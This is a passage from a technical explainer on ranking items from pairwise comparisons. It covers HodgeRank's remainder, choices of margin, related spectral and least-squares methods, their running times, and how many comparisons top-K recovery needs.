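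The harmonic part disappears when triangles fill every loop, as they do if every pair has been compared. *Analysis of Crowdsourced Sampling Strategies for HodgeRank with Sparse Random Graphs* (Osting, Xiong and colleagues, 2015) cites a result that, for n items and randomly chosen pairs, on the order of n^(3/2) distinct pairs is enough. For 100 items, n^(3/2) is 1,000, out of 4,950 possible pairs.

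Jiang and colleagues suggest that if the remainder is mostly curl, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable, but the order of items far apart can be trusted. For example, diners' preferences may form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all diners prefer the second group. *On Evaluating Perceptual Quality of Online User-Generated Videos* (2018) reports such a case, with 67% inconsistency in viewers' judgments, though viewers easily separated videos that were far apart in the ranking.

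But a large curl part does not establish that the disputed items are close in rank. When all pairs have been compared, the whole remainder is curl, however far apart those items are. For the three answers, the remainder is as large between A and C, the best and the worst, as between neighbours. Comparing the remainder on each pair with that pair's fitted margin is more informative. The remainder is twice the fitted margin for B and C, so their order is doubtful, but only 0.57 times the fitted margin for A and C.

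### The choice of margin

So far the margin has been a difference between shares of wins. Many analysts use this version. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), for example, uses it with ties counted as half a win for each side and pairs weighted by their number of comparisons. One can also transform the shares first. Xu and colleagues show that each common transform corresponds to an assumption about how win probabilities depend on score differences. In the table, f is the share of comparisons that i won, d is s_i − s_j, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

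| Margin | Formula | Assumed chance that i beats j | Gradient share for the three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2f − 1 | (1 + d)/2 | 62% |
| Log-odds | log[f/(1 − f)] | 1/(1 + e^−d), the BTL model | 60% |
| Thurstone–Mosteller | Φ⁻¹(f) | Φ(d) | 61% |
| Angular | arcsin(2f − 1) | (1 + sin d)/2 | 61% |

The choice hardly matters here because no answer wins more than 80% of its comparisons against another, but it matters more when some contests are lopsided. Using the raw margin means assuming that the chance of winning rises linearly with the score difference, which fails for large differences because a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose three items have BTL scores of 100, 10 and 1, and the data are unlimited. The raw margins are 0.82 for each neighbouring pair and 0.98 for the outer pair, but if they were score differences, the outer margin would be the sum of the other two, 1.64. About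 6% of the squared margin therefore counts as cyclic, even though there is no noise and the model allows no cycles. A cyclic remainder can also appear without a cycle among the majorities when every contest is one-sided. If A always beats B, B always beats C and A always beats C, the remainder is 11%.

Log-odds margins avoid this if BTL is right. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, prove that log-odds margins add up to zero around every cycle exactly when some set of BTL scores reproduces all the win probabilities. This condition is Kolmogorov's criterion in logarithmic form. For the three answers, the log-odds margins add up to 1.83, the logarithm of the ratio between the criterion's two products.

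HodgeRank is also closely linked to Rank Centrality. For any random walk, Jiang and colleagues define the margin in favour of j over i as log(P_ij/P_ji). This margin is a pure gradient if the walk satisfies detailed balance. Otherwise, the HodgeRank scores give the stationary distribution of the nearest walk that satisfies it. For Rank Centrality's walk, the margin is the log-odds. Fitting scores to these margins for the three answers and converting the scores back to shares gives 0.549, 0.252 and 0.199, very close to the maximum-likelihood scores.

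Log-odds exaggerate noise in one-sided contests. Changing one result in a 5–5 record moves the margin from 0 to 0.41, but changing an 8–2 record to 9–1 moves it from 1.39 to 2.20, and at 10–0 the margin is infinite. Ordinary least squares does not correct for this. As Xu and colleagues note, it coincides with maximum likelihood when the noise is Gaussian with the same variance for every comparison. The angular margin comes closest to meeting that condition because, with many comparisons, its variance is about the same at every win rate.

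Lim reproduces rankings of all 17,770 films and series in a Netflix dataset, based on about 100 million ratings, that show how much the choice of method can matter in practice. Two variants of HodgeRank, one with log-odds margins and one with linear margins, agree on the top three places, all *Lord of the Rings* films, and share 12 of their top 15 titles. A ranking by average rating shares only five of its top 15 with the log-odds version and includes titles with small, devoted audiences, such as *Trailer Park Boys*. HodgeRank counters this by giving more weight to pairs that many viewers have rated. Its lists look more sensible, but there is no true order to check them against.

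### Films, currencies and universities

The original experiments were smaller. Jiang and colleagues ranked six Netflix films whose average ratings had drifted up or down over 74 months. To cancel the drift, they compared two films only through ratings that the same customer gave in the same month. They tried three margins: the average difference in stars, the average log ratio of stars, and the share of customers who preferred one film minus the share who preferred the other. They left out log-odds because it gave poor results. As a reference, they used scores from MRQE, an online directory of film reviews.

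Jiang and colleagues favoured preference shares, which had the lowest cyclicity ratio, the fraction of the squared margin that is cyclic. They reported ratios of 0.30 for preference shares, 0.77 for star differences and 1.15 for log ratios. A fraction of a whole can't exceed 1, so the 1.15 must be a mistake, which they left unchanged in their journal manuscript. The mistake casts some doubt on the other two figures.

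The ranking with the lowest ratio also was not the one that best matched the reviews. A count from the published rankings shows that the order by preference shares disagrees with MRQE on 3 of the 15 film pairs, the order by star differences on 2, and the order by plain average rating on 4. With six films, these differences are too small to favour any method.

The researchers also used triangle sums to find doubtful placements. They divided each sum by three times the score difference for a pair. A value above 1 means the cyclic flow outweighs the fitted margin. Only two values exceeded 1, at 3.6 and 4.1, and both involved the pair *Witness* and *October Sky*, whose order changed from one method to another. However, their scores under preference shares were 0.107 and 0.111, and dividing by such a small difference makes even a slight inconsistency look large, so the two values show only that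 the films were nearly tied.

The currency example has almost no remainder. Taking logarithms turns the exchange rates among seven currencies on 6 November 2007 into margins, and a cycle would mean that someone could profit by trading in a circle. The triangle sums were zero up to rounding, and the scores gave each currency a single value. Dividing the pound's value of 3.569 by the dollar's 1.710 gives back the quoted rate of 2.09 dollars to the pound. The example illustrates a pure gradient well, but it is a weak test because the rates came from an online converter that may well have calculated some of them from others.

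In the third experiment, the researchers ranked 107 British universities by the links between their websites and compared the results with official research ratings from 2001. They built margins from the PageRank walk as described above, and the resulting HodgeRank order disagreed with the research ratings on 13.6% of pairs, more than any other method they tried. PageRank itself disagreed on 9.7%, and counting incoming links on 9.9%. When they built the margins from two steps of the walk instead of one, HodgeRank's disagreement fell to 9.8%, which was still no better than PageRank's, and the two orders differed on only 0.3% of pairs.

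### Reading a large remainder

A small remainder doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking, because judges who share a bias can be perfectly consistent. If every judge picks the longer answer, the margins may fit a set of scores very well, but those scores will measure length. Jiang and colleagues therefore overstate what a small remainder shows when they call the remainder's size a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

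A large remainder is also ambiguous, because sampling noise alone can produce one. If the three answers were equally good and coin flips settled all thirty comparisons, the triangle sum would still be at least 0.8 in absolute value about one time in five, so the observed cycle is weak evidence of anything beyond noise.

The gradient share also needs a baseline. With three items, two free score differences are available to fit three margins, so even if the margins keep their sizes but have random directions, the scores explain two-thirds of the squared margin on average. The 62% for the three answers is slightly below that, even though the majorities all fit a single order. For n items with every pair compared equally often, the random average is 2/n, or 2% for a hundred items. A share of 30% would therefore be slightly below the random average for six items but far above it for a hundred.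 Deleting the comparisons between A and C leaves a chain with no loops, which makes the gradient share 100% whatever the results were. Strang and colleagues prove that, for competitors whose traits are drawn at random, cyclic competition increases on average as more pairs can meet. Luo and Liu turn the comparison with random directions into a significance test.

The gradient share also depends on whether one measures it on average margins or on single votes. Xu and colleagues treat disagreement about the same pair as a separate part of the remainder, and averaging the votes removes this part. If each of the thirty votes on the three answers counts as +1 or −1, disagreement within pairs makes up 81% of the total, the triangle cycle 7% and the scores 12%. The gradient share of the same data is therefore 62% on average margins and 12% on single votes, so two published figures are comparable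 only if they use the same unit.

Researchers disagree about what the cyclic part usually is. Xu and colleagues regard it as mainly noise and outliers, and use it to find bad judgments. Jiang and colleagues think it may be an inherent feature of people's preferences. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds cycles into the model. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), Singh and Davidov report substantial intransitivity in real datasets whose users had rarely checked for it.

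More comparisons of the same pairs can help show whether a cycle is real or just noise, because averaging shrinks only the noise. If the three answers had the same shares of wins after 1,000 comparisons per pair, the scores and the gradient share would not change. But the triangle sum of 0.8 would be about fifteen times its standard error, too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

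## Which related methods are there, and what does each cost to run?

Most other methods for ranking from pairwise judgments are closely related to Rank Centrality or HodgeRank. Some return BTL scores and others return only an order, and their running times differ greatly when there are many items.

### Luce Spectral Ranking

Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Fast and Accurate Inference of Plackett–Luce Models*, restore the weights that Rank Centrality leaves out. They start from the likelihood equation for item i, which rearranges to

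Σ_j c_ij w_j/(w_i + w_j) = Σ_j c_ji w_i/(w_i + w_j),

where c_ij is the number of times i beat j. Picture many walkers spread over the items in proportion to the scores, with each walker at j moving to i at the rate c_ij/(w_i + w_j). The left side is then the flow of walkers into i, and the right side is the flow out. The two flows are equal for every item, so the maximum-likelihood scores are the stationary distribution of this walk.

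The rates depend on the unknown scores, so Luce Spectral Ranking (LSR) treats all scores as equal. This makes the rate from j to i proportional to c_ij, and LSR takes the stationary distribution of that walk. If every compared pair has the same number of comparisons, LSR gives the same result as Rank Centrality. Otherwise, heavily compared pairs have more influence in LSR, because it uses counts of wins where Rank Centrality uses fractions.

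The iterative version, I-LSR, recalculates the rates with the new scores, finds the new stationary distribution, and repeats. For the three answers, the first pass gives the same scores as Rank Centrality, 0.540, 0.239 and 0.221. The second gives 0.542, 0.261 and 0.197, and the fourth matches maximum likelihood to three decimals.

If a pass of I-LSR leaves the scores unchanged, they satisfy the likelihood equations, and under Ford's condition only the maximum-likelihood scores do. This doesn't prove that repeated passes converge. Maystre and Grossglauser proved convergence from any positive starting scores for a walk whose rates keep changing to match the current shares. I-LSR instead lets the walk settle before each change of rates, and it reached the maximum-likelihood scores on all five datasets they tried.

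A single pass can give only a rough approximation of the maximum-likelihood scores. On a dataset of animated images from GIFGIF, LSR's log-scores typically differed from the maximum-likelihood ones by 1.29, a factor of 3.6 in the scores. On comparisons of YouTube comedy videos, the difference was 0.42, a factor of 1.5. Rank Centrality was slightly further off on both datasets.

LSR also works when judges pick the best of several items or rank them all. It treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item. On 36 NASCAR races with 43 drivers each, its log-scores were typically 0.19 from the maximum-likelihood estimates, compared with 0.75 for a method that splits each race into pairs and treats the pairs as independent.

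### Accelerated Spectral Ranking

Because Rank Centrality divides every item's moves by the largest number of opponents, d_max, an item with few opponents has a heavy self-loop, and a walker that lands there stays for a long time. Agarwal, Patil and Agarwal (2018), in *Accelerated Spectral Ranking*, divide by the item's own number of opponents, d_i, so that

P_ij = f_ji / d_i.

From each item, the walker picks one of that item's opponents at random, picks one of the past contests between the two at random, and moves to the winner. With exact BTL data, the long-run share of time the walker spends at item i is proportional to w_i d_i, so dividing each share by d_i recovers the scores. Even on noisy data, the final estimates are the same as Rank Centrality's when every compared pair has the same number of comparisons.

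When an evaluation compares every item only with one common baseline, the comparisons form a star with the baseline at the center. Suppose the star has 500 equally good items, including the baseline. At each step, a random walk at an outer item leaves with probability 1/998 under Rank Centrality and 1/2 under Accelerated Spectral Ranking (ASR). ASR's spectral gap is 499 times larger, and its walk settles correspondingly faster.

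ASR's gap is at least as large as Rank Centrality's and at most d_max/d_min times as large, where d_max and d_min are the largest and smallest numbers of opponents any item has. That ratio was 600 in the YouTube data that Agarwal and colleagues used and 106 in a set of GIFGIF judgments about anger. When every item has the same number of opponents, as in the three-answer example, the two walks are identical, so ASR has no advantage.

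Self-loops cancel out of the balance equations, so solving those equations directly also avoids the slow mixing. But direct methods on a full matrix take time proportional to n³, which is impractical for large n.

### Springs, sports ratings and counting

Several least-squares methods solve HodgeRank's equations, or something very close to them. SpringRank, from *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks* (2017), puts a spring between winner and loser for every contest. Each spring is at rest when the winner is exactly one unit above the loser, and the scores minimise the total energy,

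Σ c_ij (s_i − s_j − 1)²,

summed over ordered pairs. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

Σ_j m_ij (s_i − s_j) = wins of i − losses of i,

which is HodgeRank's system with raw margins. SpringRank therefore gives the three answers the same scores as HodgeRank. What it adds is a tunable "temperature" that converts score differences into win probabilities. On faculty hiring, animal interactions, social support and college basketball, it often predicted results better than the BTL model did. Some of that advantage may come from tuning the temperature, which can tone down overconfident predictions.

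Kenneth Massey's ratings for American college sports keep the left side of this equation and put each team's total point difference on the right. They suit games in which a large win is more informative than a narrow one. They also assume that margins add up, so if team A is 7 points better than team B, and B is 10 points better than team C, then A should beat C by 17.

Wesley Colley's ratings ignore the size of a win. Each team's rating is

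r_i = [1 + (wins − losses)/2 + Σ_j m_ij r_j] / (2 + games played),

so a team that has not played gets 1/2. The three answers get 0.625, 0.469 and 0.406. Subtracting 1/2 and doubling shows that this is SpringRank with a ridge penalty, which has less effect as the number of games grows.

Methods based on raw win–loss margins don't recover BTL scores, and when pairs are missing they can get the order wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose X beats Z 98% of the time, Y beats V 80% of the time and V beats Z 80% of the time, and nobody has compared the other pairs. Under BTL, the odds of beating Z are 49 to 1 for X and only 16 to 1 for Y, so X is better. Raw margins place X 0.96 above Z and Y 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 above Z, so these methods wrongly rank Y first. HodgeRank with log-odds margins correctly ranks X first.

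Borda counting, which ranks items by their number or share of wins, is simpler still. Fang and colleagues point out that it ignores indirect comparisons through other items.

### Methods that return only an order

SerialRank uses the idea that neighbours in a ranking should beat, and lose to, nearly the same opponents. Fogel, d'Aspremont and Vojnovic (2014), in *Spectral Ranking using Seriation*, set C_ik to 1 if i beat k, −1 if it lost, and 0 if there is no result, with C_ii = 1. The similarity of i and j is

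S_ij = Σ_k (1 + C_ik C_jk)/2.

The similarity S_ij gives one point for each item against which i and j had the same result, and half a point for each item that at least one of them never met. If all results fit a single order, S_ij is n minus the difference between the two ranks. If we count only which answer won each majority, the similarity in the three-answer example is 2 for A and B, 2 for B and C, and 1 for A and C.

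SerialRank then forms the graph Laplacian with these similarities as edge weights and takes its Fiedler vector, the eigenvector of the second-smallest eigenvalue. In this example the vector is (1, 0, −1), up to scale. Sorting its entries gives the order A, B, C or its reverse, and the method keeps whichever has fewer upsets (contests that the lower-ranked item won). The even spacing of the entries doesn't measure how much better A is, because the similarities don't depend on the size of each majority.

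SerialRank can rank items that have the same number of wins. Suppose every pair among eight items has been compared once, and every result follows the true order except the eighth item's win over the third. The third and fourth items have four wins each, and the seventh and eighth have one each, so Borda counting and maximum likelihood tie both pairs. SerialRank still recovers the full order. A second version handles repeated comparisons by replacing each match with 1 − |f_ik − f_jk|. With enough comparisons of every pair, it recovers the correct order under BTL and many similar models.

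Sync-Rank represents ranks as angles. Cucuringu (2015), in *Sync-Rank*, converts each measured difference in rank into an angle Θ_ij, scaled so that the whole ranking fits on half a circle. It then looks for positions φ_i that maximise

Σ cos(φ_i − φ_j − Θ_ij).

A correct measurement can add 1 to this sum, and a wildly wrong one can subtract at most 1. In least squares, the penalty grows with the square of the error, so a few wild values can dominate. The exact problem is hard, but the top eigenvector of a matrix with complex entries e^(iΘ_ij) gives an approximate solution. The angles of the eigenvector's entries give the positions on the circle, and the final step chooses the starting point that produces the fewest upsets. The method suits data in which many measurements are right and the rest are almost arbitrary. Semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, gives a more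 accurate approximation, but in 2015 standard methods for it could handle only up to about 10,000 items.

Singular-vector ranking works on the table of margins. If each margin were exactly s_i − s_j, the table would have rank 2, because every column would be a combination of the scores and a column of ones. *Spectral Ranking with Covariates* (2020) describes real margins as noisy entries of such a table. Cucuringu's method takes the table's top two singular vectors, which span the plane that best fits its columns. It sorts the items by their entries in each vector and keeps the order with the fewest upsets.

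The top two singular values of such a table are always equal, so software may return any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane. Taking the direction perpendicular to the column of ones removes this ambiguity. For the three answers, that direction gives scores of 0.8, −0.2 and −0.6, which are proportional to HodgeRank's. Missing pairs enter the table as zeros. If they are missing at random, this only shrinks the pattern, but otherwise it can distort it.

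| Method | Result | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Rank Centrality, LSR, ASR | BTL scores | Outcomes close to BTL |
| I-LSR | Maximum-likelihood BTL scores | Outcomes close to BTL |
| HodgeRank with log-odds margins | BTL log-scores | Many comparisons per pair, few one-sided |
| SpringRank, Colley | Scores on a linear scale | Wins and losses, similar opponents |
| Massey | Scores in points | Point margins that add up |
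| Borda | Win totals or shares | All pairs compared about equally often |
| SerialRank | Order only | Most pairs compared, few errors |
| Sync-Rank | Order only | Rank differences, some wildly wrong |
| Singular vectors | Order only, as Cucuringu uses them | Linear margins, pairs missing at random |

### Work per pass and number of passes

With a million items and ten million comparisons, each of a different pair, an item has twenty opponents on average, and judges have compared only 0.002% of the possible pairs. A full million-by-million table would take eight terabytes, but a list of the results fits in a few hundred megabytes. Even SerialRank, whose similarity matrix S has no empty cells, can run from the list, because multiplying a vector by S means multiplying it by the sparse matrix C twice and adding a constant.

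Borda counting reads the list of comparisons once. Most of the other methods read it repeatedly, with about the same amount of work per pass. Fang and colleagues give the work per pass as proportional to the number of comparisons plus the number of items for Zermelo's updates, gradient descent and ASR. The same holds for Rank Centrality here, although it can merge repeated comparisons of a pair into a single entry. Maximum likelihood can do this too, since it needs only the counts. A pass here takes tens of millions of arithmetic operations, probably less than a second in efficient code, so the total time depends mainly on the number of passes.

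For a random walk, the number of passes grows in proportion to 1 divided by the spectral gap. Agarwal and colleagues quote bounds on this number for walks that satisfy detailed balance. Suppose the smallest long-run share is one ten-millionth and we want half the sum of the absolute errors in the shares to be at most 0.001 from any starting point. A gap of 0.1 then requires about 55 to 230 passes, and a gap of 0.002 requires about 3,100 to 11,500.

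Least-squares scores require solving one linear system in the graph Laplacian. With conjugate gradients, the standard iterative method, the number of iterations grows only as the square root of the ratio between the Laplacian's largest and second-smallest eigenvalues. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed in 2004 that a solver can take time nearly proportional to the number of compared pairs, even when few comparisons connect large parts of the graph. SpringRank also needs only sparse linear algebra, and its inventors report analysing networks with millions of nodes and edges in seconds.

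Splitting HodgeRank's remainder into curl and harmonic parts takes more computation because it requires a second least-squares fit over the triangles. If the ten million pairs were chosen at random, they would form only about 1,300 triangles, but clustered data can have far more.

For maximum likelihood, Zermelo's updates are an example of a minorise-maximise (MM) method. Each step replaces the likelihood with a simpler function that touches it at the current scores and lies below it everywhere else, then moves to the peak of that function. Progress can be slow when the graph has bottlenecks. Mark Newman proposed a faster update in 2023, which solves each item's balance equation while holding the other scores fixed:

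new w_i = [Σ_j c_ij w_j/(w_i + w_j)] / [Σ_j c_ji/(w_i + w_j)].

Fang and colleagues compared this method with Zermelo's updates and gradient descent on one simulated and three real datasets, and it needed the fewest passes on all four. It is safer to update the items one after another, because updating them all at once can make the scores diverge when nearly all comparisons are between members of two different groups, such as students and exam questions.

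Newton's method also uses the curvature of the likelihood, and it typically needs only a few steps. Under BTL, the curvature matrix is a graph Laplacian with edge weights m_ij P_ij(1 − P_ij), where P_ij is the current estimate of the chance that i beats j. If the software exploits this structure, a Newton step takes about as much computation as one HodgeRank fit. So maximum likelihood need not take much longer than least squares, even with a million items.

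### Measured timings

Maystre and Grossglauser timed several methods in 2015, running the iterative ones until the typical error in the log-scores was below 0.01. Times are in seconds, and the spectral gap is that of a simple random walk on the comparison graph.

| Dataset | Items | Judgments | Gap | LSR, one pass | I-LSR | MM | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 100 | 5,000 rankings of ten | 0.890 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 1.09 | 10.45 |
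| GIFGIF | 5,503 | 95,281 pairs | 0.408 | 1.90 | 22.3 | 109.6 | 72.4 |
| Chess | 6,174 | 63,421 pairs | 0.007 | 2.90 | 43.7 | 55.6 | 49.4 |
| YouTube | 16,187 | 1,128,704 pairs | 0.002 | 34.2 | 414 | 22,444 | did not converge |

On the YouTube data, MM took over six hours and 8,680 steps, while I-LSR took seven minutes and 12 steps. Rank Centrality took 42 seconds. If running times grew in proportion to the number of comparisons and the number of steps stayed the same, ten million comparisons would take about five minutes with LSR, an hour with I-LSR and 55 hours with MM.

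These figures predate Newman's update, so maximum likelihood now takes less computation than they suggest. The Newton solver was also off-the-shelf. Maystre and Grossglauser attribute its failures to numerically unstable steps and think that better starting points or step sizes would fix them.

The spectral gap also predicts MM's speed imperfectly. The gap is about 58 times smaller for chess than for GIFGIF, yet MM took only 181 steps on chess, compared with 119 on GIFGIF. The two results are not strictly comparable, since 45% of the chess games were ties, which required an extended model.

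### When speed matters

The speed advantage matters when there are very many items and each needs its own score. EdNet, the largest dataset that Fang and colleagues list, has 95 million records of students answering questions, and the students and questions together make up its 797,000 items. A method that needs thousands of passes over that much data can be impractical, especially if the data change daily or the analyst wants to refit the scores hundreds of times to estimate their uncertainty. One pass of LSR can then be useful by itself or as a starting point for maximum likelihood.

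For a few hundred AI models, speed is no reason to prefer one method over another. Three hundred models form 44,850 pairs, and even millions of votes reduce to a table of that size. A Newton step on a 300-by-300 matrix takes around ten million operations, or a few milliseconds on a laptop, and a thousand refits would take a minute or so. An LLM judge may well take longer to compare two answers than the laptop takes to fit all the scores.

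With so few items and plenty of data, the order often doesn't depend on the method either. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* applied 72 methods to 20 models that had each answered every question 80 times. Depending on the benchmark, between 19 and 34 of the other 71 methods ranked the models in exactly the same order as average accuracy did.

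## How many comparisons does each method need?

With a few hundred items, a computer can fit the scores in milliseconds, so most of the effort goes into collecting the judgments. Under BTL with randomly chosen pairs, maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality need the same number of comparisons up to a constant factor. This factor is close to 1 when scores are similar, but it can be large when some items are far better than the rest.

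### Enough pairs to connect the items

If pairs are chosen at random, each with probability p, then p has to exceed about (log n)/n, or some of the n items will probably never be compared. The expected number of such items is about n·e^(−np), which falls below one when np exceeds log n. With 100 items, comparing 2% of the pairs leaves about 14 items isolated on average, while comparing 10% almost never leaves any. The minimum is therefore about (n log n)/2 distinct pairs, or about seven million for a million items.

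This lower bound doesn't depend on L, so repeating comparisons doesn't reduce it. The factor of log n comes from choosing pairs at random. Someone who picks the pairs deliberately can connect 100 items in a chain with 99 pairs, although errors then add up along the chain.

### The gap at the cutoff

Once the graph is well connected, accuracy depends mainly on npL, the average number of comparisons per item. The typical error in a log-score shrinks like 1/√(npL), and the largest of the n errors is about √(log n) times larger. Finding the top K items requires the largest error to be less than half the gap Δ between the log-scores in places K and K + 1, so npL must be at least a constant times (log n)/Δ².

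Chen and Suh (2015), in *Spectral MLE*, proved that no method can improve on this rate. They defined the gap, Δ_K, as the difference between those two scores divided by the largest score. If the total number of comparisons, n²pL/2, is below a certain constant times n log n/Δ_K², every method will often get the top K wrong for some set of scores with that gap. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Statisticians call this a minimax limit, the best guarantee any method can give for the least favourable scores.

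The limit describes how the number of comparisons must grow, but it is a poor guide to the actual number needed. In Chen and Suh's proof, the constant in the limit on npL is 1/(2b⁴), where b is the dynamic range. When b is 10, the constant is 1/20,000, so the proof rules out success only with far fewer comparisons than anyone would try.

Recovering the whole order takes many more comparisons than finding the top K. The n − 1 gaps between neighbouring items, measured in the same way, add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/(n − 1). Any method therefore needs a total number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as n³ log n. For 100 items, n log n is about 460, while n³ log n is about 4.6 million.

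### Spectral MLE

Chen and Suh also designed a method that reaches the minimax rate. At the time, the known guarantees for Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood covered only average error, which is not enough to guarantee the top K. Their method, Spectral MLE, starts with Rank Centrality and then repairs individual scores:

1. Divide the compared pairs at random into two halves, and run Rank Centrality on the first half.
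2. Using the second half, find for each item the score that maximises the likelihood while all other scores stay fixed.
3. Adopt the new score only if it differs from the old one by more than a threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a number of rounds proportional to log n, lowering the threshold each time, and report the K items with the highest scores.

The initial average error is small, so only a few scores can be far off. An item's likelihood depends on its opponents' scores, most of which are already about right, so refitting moves a bad score closer to its true value. The threshold keeps the method from changing scores that are already good. It starts at around √(log n/(pL)) and falls towards √(log n/(npL)), a tenfold drop for 100 items. Splitting the data makes the proof easier, but Chen and Suh recommend using all of it in both stages, which gave them slightly better results.

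In simulations of 100 items with scores drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1, Spectral MLE had a smaller entrywise error than Rank Centrality in every setting. The advantage was greatest when few pairs were compared and each pair was compared only a few times. But Rank Centrality was also good at finding the top K items, which the theory could not yet explain.

### Either stage is enough

Chen, Fan and colleagues explained it two years later. They proved that, for a fixed dynamic range, either Rank Centrality or maximum likelihood with a ridge penalty is enough on its own to find the top K with high probability, once p is a large enough multiple of log n/n and the total number of comparisons is a large enough multiple of n log n/Δ_K². Both conditions match the minimax limit except for constants. In 2016 Jang and colleagues had proved a similar result for Rank Centrality, but only when p is at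 least about √(log n/n). For 100 items, √(log n/n) is 21% of pairs and log n/n is 4.6%. For a million items, they are 0.37% and 0.0014%.

The proof bounds Rank Centrality's entrywise error. When the scores sum to one, the largest error in any score, divided by the largest score, is at most a constant times √(log n/(npL)). The researchers also removed the √(log n) factor between Negahban and colleagues' upper and lower bounds on average error.

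In simulations with 200 items, the largest errors of the two methods were very similar and not much bigger than the average errors. They depended almost entirely on the total number of comparisons. Twenty comparisons on each of a quarter of the pairs gave about the same errors as five on every pair.

### The leave-one-out argument

To bound the error in one item's score, call the item m and use the fact that the scores π are stationary. The error π_m − w_m then splits into three parts:

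- the noise in m's own results;
- a fraction of m's own error, which the self-loop carries over;
- a weighted sum of the other items' errors, Σ_j (π_j − w_j) P_jm.

The noise in m's own results is a sum of independent errors, so standard inequalities bound it. The self-loop's contribution is always smaller than the error itself. The weighted sum of the other items' errors is harder to bound. These errors would largely average out if they were independent of the weights P_jm, but m's results helped determine every score, so the errors and weights are dependent.

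Chen, Fan and colleagues remove this dependence with an imaginary dataset, in which they replace every entry of the walk's matrix that involves m by its expected value. The scores from this dataset do not depend on m's real results, so their errors average out in the weighted sum. They are also close to the real scores, because the two datasets differ only in the comparisons that involve m. Together these two facts show that the sum is small. Repeating the argument for every item, with a different imaginary dataset each time, bounds the largest error. These n datasets are used only in the proof. The proof for maximum likelihood uses the same technique.

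These results do not settle how many comparisons are needed when scores vary widely. For a general dynamic range b, the same proofs require b² times as many comparisons with Rank Centrality and b⁴ times as many with regularised maximum likelihood. With b = 10, those factors are 100 and 10,000. The factors reflect the proof techniques, and a sharper analysis found that regularised maximum likelihood copes better with varied scores.

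### The constants differ

Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, worked out the constant for each method. They measured the gap in log-scores, Δ = θ_K − θ_{K+1}. This is a better measure of difficulty than Δ_K, which shrinks if the item at the cutoff is far below the best item, even when the odds between its neighbours stay the same. As n grows, maximum likelihood finds the exact top K with probability approaching 1 if

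npLΔ² > 2V (√(log K) + √(log(n − K)))²

by any fixed percentage. Here V measures how noisy the estimates are. Rank Centrality has the same condition with a different number, V̄, in place of V.

The condition follows from treating each estimated log-score as normally distributed around the true one, with variance V/(npL). The most underestimated of the K best items then scores about √(2 log K) standard errors too low, and the most overestimated of the other n − K scores about √(2 log(n − K)) standard errors too high. The K best items still rank above the rest if these two errors add up to less than Δ, and squaring both sides of this inequality gives the condition.

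Write P_ij for the probability that i beats j. The two variance functions for item i are

V_i = n / Σ_j P_ij(1 − P_ij) for maximum likelihood, and

V̄_i = n Σ_j (w_j/w_i) / (Σ_j P_ji)² for Rank Centrality.

The product P_ij(1 − P_ij) reaches its maximum of 1/4 in an even contest and is near zero in a one-sided contest, so V_i is at least 4 and grows as scores spread out. V̄_i also grows when some opponents have much higher scores than i, because Rank Centrality gives too much weight to contests with high scorers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, V̄_i is at least V_i, with equality only if all scores are equal.

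The V and V̄ in the theorem are worst cases over all scores with a given dynamic range. Imagine an item at the cutoff, with K items whose log-scores are higher by r₁ and n − K whose log-scores are lower by r₂. With g(t) = e^t/(1 + e^t)², the definitions in the paper simplify to

V = max n / [K g(r₁) + (n − K) g(r₂)],

V̄ = max n [K e^(r₁) + (n − K) e^(−r₂)] / [K/(1 + e^(−r₁)) + (n − K)/(1 + e^(r₂))]²,

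where both maxima run over non-negative r₁ and r₂ that add up to at most log b.

Chen, Gao and Zhang also proved that if npLΔ² is below the maximum-likelihood threshold by any fixed percentage, every method fails at least 95% of the time for some scores. Maximum likelihood therefore has the best possible constant. Rank Centrality fails in the same way below its own, higher threshold, so the difference between the two methods is not due to a loose proof. The theorems assume a bounded dynamic range, and some of the lower bounds have further technical conditions. They cover maximum likelihood without the penalty that earlier proofs needed.

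### A hundred items, ten places

Suppose we want the top 10 of 100 items, and the log-score gap at the cutoff is 0.5, so the tenth item beats the eleventh 62% of the time. Then (√(log 10) + √(log 90))² is 13.24, and the condition becomes npL > 106V. Multiplying by n/2 = 50 gives the total number of comparisons.

| Dynamic range | V | V̄ | Comparisons, maximum likelihood | Comparisons, Rank Centrality |
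|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 4.23 | 4.25 | 22,400 | 22,500 |
| 10 | 10.06 | 10.93 | 53,300 | 57,900 |
| 100 | 29.57 | 36.74 | 157,000 | 195,000 |

A gap of 0.5 implies a dynamic range of at least e^0.5 = 1.65, and the first row shows the case where the ten best items are equally good and so are the other ninety. The 22,400 comparisons could be four or five on every pair, or twenty on each of 1,120 pairs. In the table, the number of comparisons needed depends far more on the spread of the scores than on the choice of method.

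These thresholds apply to very large n, so they are approximate for 100 items. In the first row, 900 pairs match a top-ten item with one of the others. If the errors are normal, each pair comes out in the wrong order with probability about 0.00014, so the chance of any mistake in the top ten is at most about 12%.

Fewer comparisons may be enough if a few mistakes are acceptable. Under the same assumptions, the top ten would contain about one wrong item with half as many comparisons. When K is a fixed fraction of n, Chen, Gao and Zhang show that maximum likelihood's share of wrong items falls roughly like exp(−npLΔ²/(8V)), and Rank Centrality's falls at the same rate with V̄ in place of V. A short list is harder to get mostly right than a long one. The share of mistakes in a top quarter tends to zero if npLΔ²/V grows without limit, however slowly, but for a top five that ratio has to exceed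 about 2 log n.

### Why an earlier simulation missed the difference

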